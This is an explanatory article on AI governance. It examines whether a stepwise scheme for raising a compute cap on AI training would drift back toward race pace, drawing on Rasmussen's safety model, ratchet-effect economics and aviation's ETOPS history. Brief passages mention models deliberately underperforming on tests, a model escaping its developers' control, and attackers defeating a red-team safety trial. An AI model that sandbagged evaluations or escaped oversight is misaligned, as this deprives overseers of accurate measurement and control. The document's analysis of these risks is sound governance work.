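# Drift back toward race pace when AI training compute is raised in steps

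## How a step-by-step return to larger training runs would work

A stepwise return to larger training runs is one way to end a halt on the biggest AI projects. Governments that had agreed to the halt would set a limit on the size of training runs, hold a safety review, raise the limit by some factor if the review went well, and repeat. Most people who propose a halt fear that companies will build AI far more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control it. Raising the limit in stages would let researchers study each new size of model before developers built a larger one. One worry is that the increases would become larger or more frequent until AI development moved about as fast as it had in the race before the halt.

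### Compute, cap and gate

Developers train an AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its answers improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5 followed by 26 zeros.

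Compute appeals to treaty designers because it is hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that a large run needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, so inspectors can find them and check how they are used. A limit on what a model can do would target the danger more directly, but nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that would hold up against developers trying to get around them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) therefore uses compute as a stand-in.

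The *compute cap* is the most training compute that an agreement allows for one model. The *gate* is the review that developers have to pass before the cap rises. The *step size* is the factor by which the cap rises, and the *interval* is the time between rises. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, the step size is two and the interval is 12 months. For a year, no developer may use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model. The cap then rises to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the following year if developers pass the review, and otherwise stays the same.

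### How fast the cap would rise

Step size and interval together fix the pace:

yearly growth = (step size)^(12 ÷ interval in months)

The cap's growth over a year is the step size raised to the number of steps in that year. In the baseline case, a twofold step every 12 months doubles the cap each year. A twofold step every six months quadruples it (2²). Halving the interval between steps therefore has the same effect as squaring the step size.

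Doubling the cap every year would be much slower than *race pace*, the yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs when nothing limits it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that this compute has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth means doubling every 5.2 months. Developers achieved this by linking more chips together, training for longer and buying better chips, while the cost of training rose 3.5-fold a year. Over five years, yearly doubling would multiply the cap by 32, while race pace would multiply the largest run by 3,125, almost a hundred times as much.

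Scher and colleagues propose limiting training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. The table shows how long a cap starting at that level would take to return to Grok 4's scale if developers passed every gate.

| Step size | Interval | Yearly growth | Time to rise 500-fold, in whole steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 2.0 | 9 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 2.8 | 6 years |
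| 3 | 12 months | 3.0 | 6 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.0 | 4.5 years |
| 3 | 8 months | 5.2 | 4 years |
| Race pace | no steps | 5.0 | 3.9 years |

Shortening the interval between doublings of the cap from 12 months to eight raises baseline growth from 2x to 2.8x a year. Tripling the cap each year instead of doubling it raises baseline growth to 3x. Either of these small changes alone leaves growth well below race pace, but together they push it slightly above.

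Race pace may fall. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The largest training run can grow faster than the chip supply for a while by using a larger share of the chips or running longer, but not forever. Epoch AI thinks the current trends will probably continue through 2030. If unrestricted growth instead slowed to threefold a year, a scheme with yearly doubling would be much closer to race pace than the fivefold figure suggests.

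AI capabilities would also grow faster than the compute cap rises, because researchers keep finding algorithms and data that get more capability out of the same number of operations. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP some years into an agreement could therefore be much more capable than one trained with the same amount today.

How far ahead it would run is less clear. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that spending on compute also improves algorithms, so slower growth in compute slows algorithmic progress. They measure capability by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and their model implies that this length grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. On that reasoning, moving from fivefold yearly growth in compute to yearly doubling would cut the growth rate of task length to about 43% of what it was (log 2 divided by log 5). The result applies only in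 part, because their model rules out runaway progress from software alone, one of the main fears of supporters of a halt, and because a cap on single training runs would leave companies free to use their other chips for experiments on algorithms.

### Who would raise the limit

Scher and colleagues, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would start with an agreement that bans all training above 10²⁴ FLOP. This limit is so strict that some models the public can already download exceed it, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and would train under monitoring, while anyone could train freely below that range. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, since a compute limit alone would not stop models from improving.

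A council with the United States and China as its first members would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The thresholds could change after the agreement took effect, and Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over modifications so that the agreement can respond quickly to events. The same arrangement would let the two governments raise the cap quickly if they wanted to. But the agreement's designers expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, and Finke reports that their conditions for ending it include an "established consensus" that methods of alignment (getting an AI's goals to match what people intend) work on superintelligent systems.

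Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, assumes a similar compute limit and focuses on how to loosen it, which earlier proposals had mostly not addressed. The limit would rise in "a series of gradual increases", each taking effect only once the parties met what Finke calls a *relaxation condition*. This condition is the standard for passing the gate described above.

Finke rates the candidates by whether they track the real risk, whether the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. The first two criteria often conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but gives almost no information about risk. Progress in safety research tracks the risk better, but the parties could argue for years about whether it has happened.

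One possible test would require a model above some level of capability to withstand paid attackers. In one such trial that Finke describes, testers spent a combined 3,000 hours on a system. They succeeded on many individual test cases, but none got harmful output on all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days. Whether a model passed such a test would depend on how many people attacked it and for how long.

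Finke recommends a first period of five years with the limit already in place, rather than choosing a condition for relaxing it now. During that time the signatories would set up a new organization to propose conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The signatories would then have to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Deadlock would therefore not keep the cap in place for long, because unless the parties agreed to an extension, the limit would end altogether, a far larger step than any doubling.

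A signatory could also leave with four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest build of a frontier data center so far took about that long, and a signatory needs to be free in time to stay ahead of an outside country that has begun to catch up. Finke's plan does not set the step size or the interval between steps. It also leaves open who decides, since one variant would let a subset of the signatories move the agreement to its next phase.

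The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, has published a plan that limits capability instead of compute. *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario that the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), new training runs stop in 2029, restart in 2030 under joint rules, stop again in 2035 once AI matches the best human experts in every field, and resume in 2040.

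Between the two pauses, the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, says they raise it at the same time and rate, and as fast as they safely can, partly because the designers expect a slow deal to fall apart. When the countries disagree about what to allow, their leaders bargain, which the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* singles out as a gap in the plan.

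The pace formula does not apply directly to a ceiling on capability, but hardware growth in the scenario gives some idea of the speed. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, another critique, puts the rise in total compute at about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Counting from 2030, that is roughly 4.6-fold a year for three years and 1.9-fold a year for the next seven. These figures are for the world's total compute, which can grow faster or slower than the largest single run. Still, a regime that most readers would call a slowdown deliberately begins with hardware growing at close to the current race pace for training runs.

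In August 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives four tentative options for what the United States could do by itself. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. A more lasting rule would set quotas, perhaps 70% of a company's compute for outside customers, 25% for safety research whose code and results the company has to publish, and 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with deep access to the companies would check the shares, and the government would adjust them as it measured how capable the models had become. Unlike a cap, a quota would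 let a company do more capability research as it acquired more chips. If its stock of chips doubled, the same 5% would support twice as much of this research without the company having to pass a gate.

The alternative to quotas is a limit on which AI models companies may use to automate their own research. The group's best guess is that the limit should allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This limit also loosens automatically as newer models pass the nine-month mark.

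The most ambitious option is a limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a threshold, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Of the four options, this comes closest to a full gate, because a company could move faster only by showing that it was safe to do so. The AI Futures Project considers it the best option if the government carries it out well, but also the one that needs the most preparation. However, the group would let the US relax the threshold if China accelerated, which would raise the permitted risk without new evidence that American models were safer.

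The idea of stopping and restarting based on safety tests is older than all of these plans. Finke cites a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett for "coordinated pausing", in which AI developers would stop together when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities and resume once they had adequate safeguards. That proposal relied mainly on the companies, while the recent plans rely on governments.

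None of these schemes is in force. Finke describes efforts toward an international agreement as "in very early stages", and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their scheme does not yet exist. *Plan A* puts the chance that governments will carry it out at between 3% and 15%, according to Hamamoto.

### Three ways the pace could creep up

*Drift* is the movement of a stepwise scheme toward race pace without evidence that would justify it. If safety research went well and the parties responded by doubling the cap every six months instead of every year, the faster rise would not be drift.

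The worry has three parts, and the first is that developers would rarely fail a gate. The growth rates in the table assume a pass every time, so they are the fastest that each set of terms allows. If developers failed half the gates, and each failure delayed them by a full interval, the baseline cap would grow about 1.4-fold a year instead of twofold. A gate that nobody ever fails doesn't slow growth below the rates in the table, and its review becomes a formality. But a perfect *pass record*, the list of past gate decisions, could mean either that the models were safe or that the gate was too weak to catch unsafe ones.

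Second, the standard for passing could slip. Reviewers will sometimes meet an *anomaly*, a test result or incident outside what the gate's standard expects. They can hold the cap until someone explains the anomaly, or decide that it falls within acceptable limits and let the cap rise. If they let the cap rise often enough in such cases, models will pass that would have failed at the start, even though the agreement's written terms haven't changed.

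The parties could also change the terms to allow larger steps or shorter intervals between them. The cap could then return to race pace even if the gate worked as designed, because the reviewers judge whether a step is safe to take, while the governments decide how large the steps are and how often they come.

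## The case that a stepwise scheme drifts back toward race pace

The argument that a stepwise scheme would speed up starts with developers, who come to expect the next pass after a few gates and prepare for a larger training run before the review begins. They have little choice because construction is slow. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data center takes 12 months, according to Epoch AI figures that Finke cites. If the interval between steps is also 12 months, a developer that wants to use the higher cap as soon as it takes effect has to break ground just after passing the previous gate. Even a developer that could match the record of four months would probably have to start before the reviewers had finished. Lenders, chip makers and power companies then sign contracts that also assume a pass.

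### What a refusal costs, and who pays

By the time of the review, the developer has already paid for its data center. If a hypothetical data center costs $20 billion and its owner writes it off over five years, each month it sits idle costs about $333 million. A six-month delay costs $2 billion, and waiting a full year for the next gate costs $4 billion.

The real loss could be smaller because, as the AI Futures Project points out, companies could earn revenue from spare compute by running existing models for customers. If the revenue covered 70% of the monthly write-off, the loss would fall to $100 million a month. But the developer would also forgo whatever it had hoped to earn from the new model, which might be worth more than the data center.

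A developer can read its monthly loss from a refusal off its accounts, but the harm that the refusal prevents is much harder to estimate. Suppose the feared catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. A six-month delay that costs $2 billion is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 5,000. If the delay removes a risk of 1 in 2,000, it saves $5 billion on average, but if it removes a risk of 1 in 20,000, it saves only $500 million and the reviewers should have let the step go ahead. It is hard to see how any safety test could tell those two risks apart.

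The costs and benefits also fall on different people. One company and its investors lose the $2 billion, so they have a strong reason to hire lobbyists. The $5 billion benefit is divided among eight billion people, which comes to about 60 cents each. The company can also show everyone its idle data center, but if the reviewers were right to refuse, they can never show that they prevented a catastrophe, because it didn't happen.

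*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the same imbalance on a far larger scale. Under *Plan A*, if the United States or China broke their deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centers. The critique gives reasons to doubt that either government would go through with this, because both countries would lose their data centers and the economic costs would be "certain and enormous". It cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against US export controls on its chips as an example of the political pressure to expect. Governments would find it easier to refuse to raise a cap than to bomb a data center, but they might have to refuse many times.

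The pressure would also grow with each step. If chips kept improving at the recent rate, with costs rising 3.5-fold for every fivefold rise in compute, a cap that doubled every year would raise the cost of the largest run by about 40% a year (2 × 3.5 ÷ 5 = 1.4). If data center costs rose at the same rate, the equivalent of the hypothetical $20 billion building would cost $108 billion after five steps, and each month of waiting would cost $1.8 billion. Reviewers' refusals would therefore be most expensive late in the scheme, when the models are most capable and a mistake could do the most damage.

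### Pressure on the reviewers

Some supporters of gradual scaling expect this pressure themselves. In its proposal to limit the risk from each company's operations, the AI Futures Project predicts that companies will try to convince the assessors that their AIs are safe. It concedes that "it's difficult to build an institution that's robust to this kind of pressure". It adds that a bad version of the scheme could displace rules that are harder to game.

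The AI Futures Project was writing about monthly limits on risk, but the problem also applies to a compute cap. Inspectors can check chips to see whether a developer has stayed under the cap, but the decision to raise it depends on someone's judgment that the next step is safe. The AI Futures Project notes that nobody can prove such a judgment was biased, while a company that secretly misuses its compute leaves evidence. The limit in a stepwise scheme is therefore fairly easy to enforce, but the procedure for loosening it is much easier to influence.

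This is a prediction by people who work on AI governance, and they don't count how often similar institutions have given in to pressure. Companies' own promises to pause are closer to a test, and Anthropic, for one, has since revised its promise.

Finke expects companies to work hard to meet any condition for raising the limit, whatever its purpose, but also expects some people to try to keep the limit even after larger runs become safe. If the condition were a period without AI-related incidents, those people could cause one on purpose. Still, companies with idle data centers would usually have more money than people trying to keep the limit, and a more urgent reason to spend it.

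### Rasmussen's model of migration toward danger

Reviewers could become more lenient even if nobody lobbied them. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents for decades, developed a model of how organizations come to work close to the limits of safety without anyone deciding to. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes work as moving within three boundaries. The organization goes broke if it crosses the first, the staff have more work than they can accept if it crosses the second, and the work becomes unsafe if it crosses the third.

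Inside this space, people constantly vary how they do their jobs to suit the day's conditions. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random motion of gas molecules. On their own, they would not move the organization in any consistent direction. But managers press for lower costs, and workers discover which methods take less effort. These pressures move the organization away from bankruptcy and overwork, toward the remaining boundary.

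People get little warning as they approach the limit of safe operation. Hazardous industries have several independent defenses, so usually nothing happens when someone skips one, and the next person sees no reason to restore it. Whether a shortcut is safe then depends on which other defenses have lapsed, often in departments that the person taking it never deals with.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate groups had made decisions about the ship's equipment, truck loads, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, each trying to save time or money. Together, these decisions left the ship with impaired stability, a hurried crew and an unsafe docking routine. Rasmussen argues that if someone had prevented the final error in such a case, another ordinary slip would probably have caused an accident later.

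At a compute gate, the company's staff and the reviewers would look for easier ways to produce and read the evidence. They might reuse last year's test plan, sample fewer results or accept a summary in place of raw data. Each shortcut would seem harmless as long as other safeguards held. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so nobody could say how close the models were to being dangerous. Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster describes a similar gradual change at NASA, which she called normalization of deviance.

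Rasmussen also traced how outside checks on shipping weakened. In the depressed market of the 1980s, competition made insurers and national maritime authorities ineffective as checks. Shipowners gained influence over the classification societies, the private bodies that certify whether ships are sound, and the two groups did not keep legislators properly informed. The AI Futures Project mentions ship classifiers as one possible pattern for how governments could approve independent AI auditors. Shipping is only one industry, but its history suggests that a certifier can become less independent when the companies it inspects are short of money.

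Rasmussen's model has limits as evidence for drift at a gate. He built it largely from accident investigations, which leave out organizations that faced the same pressures and stayed safe. The model predicts which way an organization will move but not how fast. A ferry company's staff make thousands of small choices that nobody records, while a gate would produce one formal decision a year, in front of a rival government with its own reasons to object. Drift would be easier to hide in the many small choices behind that decision, such as which tests to run and for how long.

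Rasmussen thought migration could be stopped. He preferred to identify the boundary, make it visible to the people doing the work, and let them practice near it. A wider safety margin tends not to help, because people adapt and use it up, and safety campaigns counter cost pressure only while managers keep them going. His approach depends on good measurement, since "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". A gate could meet that standard if its tests gave clear warning before models became dangerous. Otherwise, its reviewers would be in the same position as the ferry's managers.

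### The ratchet effect in economics

When planners base next year's target partly on this year's output, a factory that produces more this year faces a higher target next year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this way of setting targets almost universal in economic planning and analyzes how a manager would weigh a reward now against tougher targets later. When managers respond by producing less than they could, economists call it the *ratchet effect*.

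*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) analyzes the problem for a planner who deals with one firm over two periods. The planner doesn't know how productive the firm is and can't commit to how the terms will change.

Made-up numbers in their example cost formula show why a strong factory might hide its ability. Making *y* units costs a weak factory *y*²/2 and a strong one *y*²/4. The planner pays 10 per unit and charges a fixed fee of 50, so a weak factory does best by making 10 units and just breaks even. A strong factory would earn the most this year by making 20, but the planner would then realize it was strong and raise the fee to 100, which would take all of its profit next year. If it makes only 10 and the planner believes this is its best, the fee stays at 50.

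| Strong factory's choice in year 1 | Year 1 output | Year 1 profit | Year 2 profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show full capacity | 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Pretend to be weak | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 |

Governments running a stepwise scheme are in a position similar to the planner's. Developers know more about their models than reviewers do, and governments can't easily promise today how large the steps will be in five years. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners rarely commit themselves in advance. A planner stays free to change the terms, and a successor may feel no duty to keep them. A plan that covers every contingency is also hard to write, especially for a planner who expects to learn more later. Presidents and party leaders who agreed on a compute cap would face the same difficulties.

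A factory manager dreads a higher target because it demands more work for the same reward, but a higher compute cap is a permission that developers want, so they would try to look as safe as possible. The theory also doesn't predict that a cap would only ever go up, because in the model the planner offers easier terms to a firm that seems weak. People who think a cap would be hard to lower need another reason, such as the cost of leaving finished data centers idle.

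Developers would have a motive to hold back wherever a good result led to stricter rules. Freixas and colleagues give the example of pollution controls on cars, where a carmaker that shows it can clean up exhaust cheaply can expect a tighter limit. An AI developer might similarly avoid revealing the best safeguards it could afford, in case reviewers then demanded them at every gate. The AI Futures Project warns that if high capability scores brought tighter limits, companies might make their models underperform on purpose during tests, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this.

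Evidence on how people respond to rising targets is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments on the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back output because they expect high output to raise their targets. The effect was substantial without competition in the labor market and nearly disappeared with it. A developer under a worldwide agreement would be closer to the situation without competition, since it would have no rival regulator to turn to.

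*The Ratchet Effect*, a study of senior managers based on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after a good year. Yet managers who had done well tended to find the next target easier, so the study rejects the idea that rising targets undermined their incentives. This tendency was stronger where the employer could make credible long-term commitments. Larger steps under a compute cap may likewise not be a sign of drift. If governments enlarge the steps after several good reviews, safety methods may have improved even faster, and the larger step could be easier to take safely than the smaller one before it. Observers would have to look at the safety evidence as well as the size of the step to tell the difference.

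### One late decision instead of many steps

Some people conclude that governments should keep the halt in place for a long time and then decide once whether to end it, rather than raise training compute in steps.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, also favors a long halt, though for other reasons. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends first building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development worldwide, and at some point using it for a coordinated halt. Scher and colleagues want the halt to be long because alignment is probably difficult and nobody can predict when models will become dangerous. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Ending a halt planned for decades early would be easier than extending one planned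 to be short.

Drift gives supporters of a long halt another argument. Without regular gates, there would be no series of passes to make the next one seem certain, and investors would have no scheduled increase to build for. There would also be fewer chances to make a mistake. With yearly doubling, a cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would take nine gates to reach the scale of Grok 4. If reviewers had an independent 10% chance at each gate of approving a step they should have refused, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 61% (1 − 0.9⁹), compared with 10% for a single decision.

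But a wrong approval at one gate only lets training runs double, and reviewers can look at the results before the next doubling, whereas a wrong approval at the end of a halt could allow the whole 500-fold increase at once. The 10% figure is also generous to the single decision, because everyone with an interest in the outcome would concentrate on it.

Finke raises this problem about agreements that expire on a fixed date. Everyone who wants to influence governments can time their efforts to that date. Developers who expect no renewal can also spend the agreement's last years preparing for its end. Governments might restrict these preparations too, but that would make the agreement harder to enforce.

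Preparation during a halt could make the first jump afterward very large. If developers' total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year through a five-year halt, they would have almost 100 times as much at the end, whereas doubling the cap every year would have raised it only 32-fold. A halt that let chips accumulate could therefore end in a single increase larger than all the steps it was meant to avoid combined.

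Critics of *Plan A* see a similar danger in its long pause on software progress. They call the accumulated chips "dry tinder" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make such an explosion about five times faster. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses this estimate to calculate that the explosion would run 25 times faster than without the extra compute if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. These figures extrapolate a rough estimate across several tenfold increases in compute, but even a much weaker effect would make a sudden end to a long pause more dangerous.

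Scher and colleagues address part of this. They would end the halt when certain conditions were met, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, so developers would have no fixed date to prepare for. Their restrictions on algorithm research would also limit the jump when the halt ends, since on past trends the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. But they would let existing chips stay in use under monitoring. They acknowledge that a country could then break the agreement and build up quickly, whereas dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them might lengthen that buildup to a decade or more. They accept the risk to keep the benefits of today's AI.

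Companies would also lose potential income every month under a long halt, with no prospect of a higher cap next year to keep them patient. They could argue again for ending it whenever a new government took office. So concern about drift is a good reason to prefer a long halt only if the halt also limits the supply of chips and has enough political support to survive changes of leadership.

Others would keep the steps but set firm rules for them, so that nobody could enlarge a step just because the last review had gone well. The model by Freixas and colleagues supports this in principle. A planner who can make a binding commitment always does at least as well as one who can't, because the planner can commit to whatever it would have done anyway. Openness might help ensure that a commitment is kept. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wants AI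 companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that a model learns in training, so that outside groups can check their work. If reviewers began to accept weaker evidence, outsiders who could see the same test results might notice, even if both governments preferred to keep quiet.

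## The case that faster steps can be earned

Rules that stop governments from enlarging a step on weak evidence would also stop them when the evidence was strong. A small first step makes sense because reviewers know little about how larger models behave. After several gates they should know more, but if the cap still doubled only once a year, what they had learned would not have affected the pace. On this view, a scheme that speeds up as evidence accumulates is working as intended.

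Shortening the interval between steps could bring people the benefits of larger models years sooner. A cap that doubles every year takes nine years to rise about 500-fold. If safety methods were well ahead of the models after three years, and governments cut the interval to six months, the other six doublings would take three years instead of six. The agreement might also keep more support, because companies that had passed every gate could not complain that doing so had earned them nothing.

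The chance to earn faster steps could also encourage better safety work. On a fixed schedule, a developer gains nothing by beating the gate's standard. If better results brought the next step forward, developers would have a reason to pay for them. Aviation regulators have done roughly this since the 1980s, when they began letting twin-engine airliners fly much farther from an airport.

### Twin-engine airliners and the 60-minute rule

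A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if that one also fails, the airplane can only glide. Regulators therefore limit how far it may fly from an airport where it could land. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) measures this distance in minutes of flight on one engine. Flights beyond the basic limit of 60 minutes need an approval known as ETOPS, originally short for extended twin-engine operations.

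The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the limit to 1936, when an airline flying twin piston-engine aircraft had to show that its route had landing fields every 100 miles. The 60-minute rule followed in 1953. As engines became more reliable, airlines pressed for longer routes, and the FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977. The FAA raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985, so that twins could cross the Atlantic, and to 180 minutes in 1988.

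The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) then allowed approvals beyond 180 minutes. Boeing (2011) announced an approval of up to 330 minutes for its 777. Van Wagenen (2014), in *EASA Certifies A350 XWB for Up To 370 Minute ETOPS*, reported that the European regulator had approved the Airbus A350 for up to 370 minutes, before the airplane entered service. The FAA later approved the A350 for up to 300 minutes, according to Airbus' *FAA approves A350 XWB for ‘beyond 180 minutes’ ETOPS* (2016), and Airbus expected approval for 370 later that year.

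The main test for each allowance is how often engines shut down in flight, averaged over 12 months across all airplanes worldwide with the same airframe and engine. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets the highest acceptable rate at 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 for more than 180 minutes. The test was still in force in September 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes the regulations.

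At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, a twin-engine plane loses one engine about once in 25,000 hours of flight. The chance that the other engine fails during a three-hour diversion is then about 1 in 17,000. Multiplying the two gives one double failure in about 420 million flight hours. The last column of the table gives this figure for each allowance, assuming that every diversion lasts as long as the rules permit and that the two failures are unrelated.

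| Allowance | First approved | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours (US rule) | Flight hours per double failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 420 million |
| 207 minutes | 2000 | 0.02 | 360 million |
| 330 minutes | 2011 | 0.01 | 910 million |
| 370 minutes | 2014 (Europe) | 0.01 | 810 million |

As the allowance rose from 120 to 330 minutes, the calculated risk fell to about a ninth. Even at the lowest standard, a manufacturer whose engines met a rate of 0.05 but not 0.02 could get 120 minutes only by listing repairs and changes that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

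The requirement did not tighten with every extension. In 2000 the industry asked to extend the 180-minute allowance by 15% in the North Pacific, and the FAA agreed without demanding a lower shutdown rate. European and British regulators later argued that these flights should meet the 0.01 standard. The FAA replied that they were basically 180-minute flights, because airlines could use the extra 27 minutes only when the usual airports were unavailable. Beyond 180 minutes, European regulators wanted the required rate to fall gradually as the allowance grew. The FAA preferred a single rate, reasoning that at 0.01 other dangers, such as a cargo fire, mattered more than losing both engines.

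### The safety record

In 1985, twin-engine planes made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month. By 2004 they made more than 1,000 a day, and engines shut down less than half as often as in the 1980s. Before ETOPS, the FAA thought the best rate the industry could achieve was 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, but the rate fell to 0.01 or lower. The agency credits better designs and aggressive maintenance, which manufacturers introduced to keep their fleets within the ETOPS limits. This is the strongest evidence that an earned allowance can improve safety, since the companies wanted longer routes and could get them only with better engines.

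ETOPS traffic kept growing. In AviationPros' *Boeing Secures Extended Operations on 777* (2011), a Boeing manager said Boeing twins had made more than seven million ETOPS flights since 1985 and were adding over 50,000 each month. This is a manufacturer's count, and it doesn't include a shutdown rate for the years after 2004.

The close calls that worried the FAA had little to do with engine reliability, and a gate that measures only reliability can miss such dangers. The FAA cites two twin-engine planes that landed without power, one in 1983 after the crew took on too little fuel and one in 2001 after a fuel leak the crew hadn't noticed. Neither was an American flight, but the FAA thought the same could happen in the United States and called the safe landings "extremely lucky". The 2007 rule therefore required new designs to warn pilots when they had too little fuel to reach their destination.

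Regulators also withdrew some allowances. Over about a year, several Rolls-Royce engines on Boeing 787s failed, and inspectors found cracked blades in others. The manufacturer found that some blades vibrated dangerously at high thrust. After one engine failed, pilots would run the other at high thrust for hours, so the first failure made a second more likely. The table above assumes that failures are unrelated, which was not true of these engines.

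The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave airlines three days to add new limits to their flight manuals, without asking for comments first. The ETOPS allowance for the affected 787s fell from 330 to 140 minutes, and their engines powered about a quarter of all 787s, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). In January 2019 the FAA also limited a related group of engines through a directive in the Federal Register (2019), although no American airline then flew the affected airplanes.

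The history is some evidence against the view that pressure on reviewers leads to drift. Airlines and manufacturers pushed for longer allowances for decades and mostly got them, yet engines became safer and the regulator still cut an allowance when it found a fault.

### What AI training lacks

ETOPS worked partly because engine failures were frequent, measurable and mostly harmless. Regulators could count shutdowns of one engine and use them to estimate the risk of losing both, without waiting for that to happen. A type of airplane normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service before approval, enough to expect about five shutdowns at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours.

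AI models also fail often, but nobody knows how to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a count of small failures. A model that made fewer coding mistakes would not necessarily be less likely to escape its developers' control.

Even in aviation, failure rates are unreliable for small fleets. A single engine shutdown in a fleet of ten heavily used twin-engine planes puts an airline over the 0.01 limit for a year, while a fleet of 100 can have seven and stay within it. The FAA therefore looks for a common cause and doesn't revoke an airline's approval for a high rate alone. Yearly gates on AI training would produce only nine decisions in nine years, far too few to calculate a failure rate with any confidence.

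Airliners are also a stable technology. An engine that has run well for years will probably run well tomorrow, because it is the same design doing the same job. But each rise in a compute cap would let developers train a model that nobody had seen before.

The closest parallel in aviation is the approval of new airplanes without service experience. In 1994, according to the Federal Register (2003), the FAA set conditions for approving the Boeing 777 for 180-minute diversions as soon as it certified the airplane. Under the current regulations, a manufacturer must show that it has fixed the relevant faults of its earlier airplanes. It must run the new engine through a long test and take it apart afterward, then fly diversions of the maximum length with one engine off. It must also report and resolve every significant problem that turns up.

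The FAA relaxed its demands on airlines in a similar way. At first an airline had to fly an airplane for a year before it could get 120-minute approval, then fly at 120 minutes for another year before it could get 180. An accelerated process later let airlines substitute other evidence for that experience, and the FAA granted most subsequent approvals that way. The waiting periods largely disappeared, which a critic could call drift, but the FAA replaced them with written tests and had been granting approvals for nine years when it set the terms for the 777.

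AI developers would have much less time to build up such experience. The ETOPS allowance took 61 years to rise about sixfold, from 60 minutes to 370. A compute cap that doubled every year would grow sixfold in less than three years.

Withdrawing approval would also be harder. Governments could lower the cap for future training runs and order companies to switch off a model in their own data centers, but they could not recall a model that the public had downloaded or a thief had copied. The 787s, by contrast, could keep flying on routes within 140 minutes of an airport, which limited the disruption and gave the FAA a familiar standard to return to.

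Demand for longer flights also had a natural end. In Australian Aviation's *Airbus highlights A350's ETOPS abilities*, an Airbus manager explained why the company had stopped seeking 420 minutes: "There is nowhere we can't go with 370 minutes." AI training compute, by contrast, has no obvious level at which developers would stop asking for more.

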